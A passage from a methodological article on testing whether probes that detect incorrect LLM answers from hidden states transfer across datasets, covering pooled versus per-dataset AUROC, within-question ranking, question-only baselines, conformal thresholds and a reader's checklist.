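They then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. Logistic regression scored 0.514, a random forest 0.503, and a small neural network 0.552. Transfer between tasks inside RAGTruth was also close to chance, but logistic regression scored only 0.56 to 0.60 in that experiment even when trained and tested on the same task, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. They had chosen the layer for its pooled score, which may favour layers that identify the task over layers that detect errors.

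A pooled test set can distort a curve in either direction. Split the pairs of correct and incorrect answers into those from the same dataset, a share $w$, and those from different datasets. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{same}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}.$$

A false gain appears when a new source only teaches the probe to recognise the dataset with the higher success rate, the shortcut described earlier for pooled training data. The pooled score can also hide a real gain, by the same formula. With five datasets of equal size and equal success rates, $w$ is one fifth, so an improvement of 0.05 inside every dataset may raise the pooled score by only 0.01, and the curve looks flat.

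AUROC on an equal mixture of test datasets isn't the same as the average of the AUROCs for each dataset, because most of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers it compares come from two different datasets. Deng and colleagues justify testing on such a mixture by saying that it amounts to averaging over the datasets. Their main results avoid the problem because they average a separate AUROC for each dataset.

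Averaging within datasets doesn't remove cues inside a single dataset, such as a question's topic or the year it mentions. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that use only the prompt and its category. On 784 questions, the correctness probe for Qwen3 1.7B was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier, a margin within the variation between folds. On obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points worse. A small positive margin would be doubtful anyway, because the probe used the best of 29 layers and the baseline was the best of only four classifiers.

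The result depended heavily on the model. On balanced samples from PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure entities, the margin was 4.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. When Kazei moved the probes between datasets, the Llama probe also kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label, while transfer for Qwen and Gemma collapsed. Because the 81% is relative to that baseline, it doesn't show how well a text classifier would have transferred.

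### Check whether the probe ranks answers or only questions

Even within one dataset, a probe can score well by recognising which questions are easy for the model. That may be enough for deciding which questions to send to a person, but it can't help choose the best of ten answers to the same question.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained a linear probe on TriviaQA, using the last hidden state between the model's reasoning and its answer. They sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 questions from four factual datasets. The within-question AUROC compares correct answers only with incorrect answers to the same question, so it leaves out questions the model always got right or always got wrong. In the table, "answer frequency" is an untrained score that ranks each answer by how many of the ten samples agree with it.

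| Model | Dataset | Overall AUROC | Within-question AUROC | Answer frequency, within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| | EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| | SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |
| Ministral 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 |
| | EntityQuestions | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 |
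| | Natural Questions | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 |
| | SimpleQA | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 |

Across all four datasets, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Both are better than chance but about the same as counting matching answers, which scored 0.637 and 0.669. Picking the answer with the highest probe score did almost no better than a majority vote. Armstrong and colleagues similarly tried to choose among TriviaQA answers with a direction learned from ARC, and failed.

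The overall AUROC hardly depends on how well a probe ranks answers to the same question. For Qwen on TriviaQA, 266 questions had both right and wrong answers, and each gives at most 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The whole set has about 19.8 million such pairs, so no more than one in about 3,000 compares answers to the same question. Perfect ranking within every question would raise the overall AUROC by less than 0.0001.

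A rising curve may therefore mean that the probe learned more from the new sources about which questions are hard. If the new sources instead make the probe better at choosing between answers to the same question, the overall curve will stay flat. Plotting the within-question AUROC as well would show either case, but estimating it precisely takes many questions. With about 1,000 mixed questions, Xi and colleagues report a 95% interval of roughly ±0.02, so a gain of 0.01 would be hard to detect.

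An easier test is to train a second probe that reads only the question. In a smaller comparison over two models and three datasets, Stacey and colleagues trained probes on a mixture that excluded the target dataset. A probe on the last token before the answer had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.25, and one that averaged hidden states over the answer had 0.29, so most of the transferable signal was available before the model wrote anything. Reading the answer mattered much more when the training data came from a different task, where the question-only probe scored 0.07 and the answer probe scored 0.25.

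Consistent mistakes are a separate problem, because the model never gives a correct answer to compare them with. Xi and colleagues trained another probe on MMLU and asked Qwen3 each test question with the options in four different orders. When the model's usual answer changed with the order, 42% of answers were right and the average probe score was 0.57. When its usual answer was the same wrong one in every order, only 4% of answers were right, yet the average score was 0.67. On these questions, the probe's scores tracked the model's consistency more closely than its correctness.

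### Test the decision threshold as well as the ranking

Someone using a probe usually has to accept or reject each answer, so a threshold must transfer along with the ranking. Azizian and colleagues tested this with their six-source probes. They wanted the probe to accept at most 30% of incorrect answers, which is a false positive rate of at most 0.3. Recall is the share of correct answers the probe accepts.

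| Threshold | Mean false positive rate | 80th percentile | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Standard conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Standard (split) conformal calibration sets the threshold using incorrect answers that were not used to train the probe. With $n$ such answers and a target rate of $\alpha$, it sorts their scores and uses the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the bottom. For 99 incorrect answers and a target of 0.3, that is the 70th lowest score. A new incorrect answer then has at most a 30% chance of scoring above the threshold, provided it comes from the same distribution as the calibration answers.

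A new dataset breaks that condition. The mean rate of 0.25 met the target rate, but in a fifth of the tests (each a combination of target dataset and repetition) the rate was about 0.47 or higher. A user with one target dataset can't rely on the mean, because the rate on that dataset may be much higher.

The multi-task version treats whole tasks as samples and sets a threshold meant to hold on most new tasks. It kept the rate low, but the probe accepted only 24% of correct answers. Azizian and colleagues created the tasks by randomly splitting the six source datasets into subtasks of 1,000 answers, which adds tasks but no new domains. The low rates on these seven datasets therefore don't guarantee a low rate on another dataset.

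Most of the lost recall comes from poor ranking. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow normal curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 has a recall of about 0.27 at a false positive rate of 0.09. An AUROC of 0.90 would raise recall to 0.68 at the same false positive rate.

A probe can also rank answers well but give unusable probabilities. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA probe had an AUROC of 0.864 but a calibration error of 0.398. The model solved 94% of these problems, compared with 73% of the TriviaQA questions, but a different success rate doesn't always cause poor calibration. On EntityQuestions, another factual dataset, the model was right only 27% of the time, yet the same probe's calibration error was 0.014.

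A change in threshold can produce a false gain in any accuracy curve. If two balanced classes have average scores two standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them gives 84% accuracy, and one set two standard deviations too high gives 58%. If adding a dataset moves the threshold back to the middle, accuracy rises by 26 points although the AUROC stays at 0.92. A badly placed threshold can also hold accuracy near 50% while the ranking improves, which looks like a plateau. Resetting the threshold with a few labels from the target dataset would reveal either problem.

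### A checklist for reading a claim of transfer

Many papers fail at the first comparison. In Stacey and colleagues' survey of work on probe robustness, 46% of papers left out a strong untrained baseline, and 54% tested only one kind of shift. These questions cover the faults most likely to change a paper's conclusion:

1. Did the researchers keep the target dataset, and close copies of it, out of every choice, including the layer, the token position and the threshold?
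2. Does the transferred probe beat an untrained score on the same answers, for each model separately?
3. How far is it below a probe trained on the target, and is that ceiling high enough to matter?
4. Could a classifier that sees only the question, the format or the name of the dataset do as well?
5. Did they compute AUROC inside each dataset before averaging?
6. If the probe is meant to choose between answers, does the paper report a within-question AUROC?
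7. With the threshold fixed in advance, what are the false positive rate and recall on the worst dataset?
8. Do the tests include a different task as well as a similar dataset, and did the model write the answers itself?
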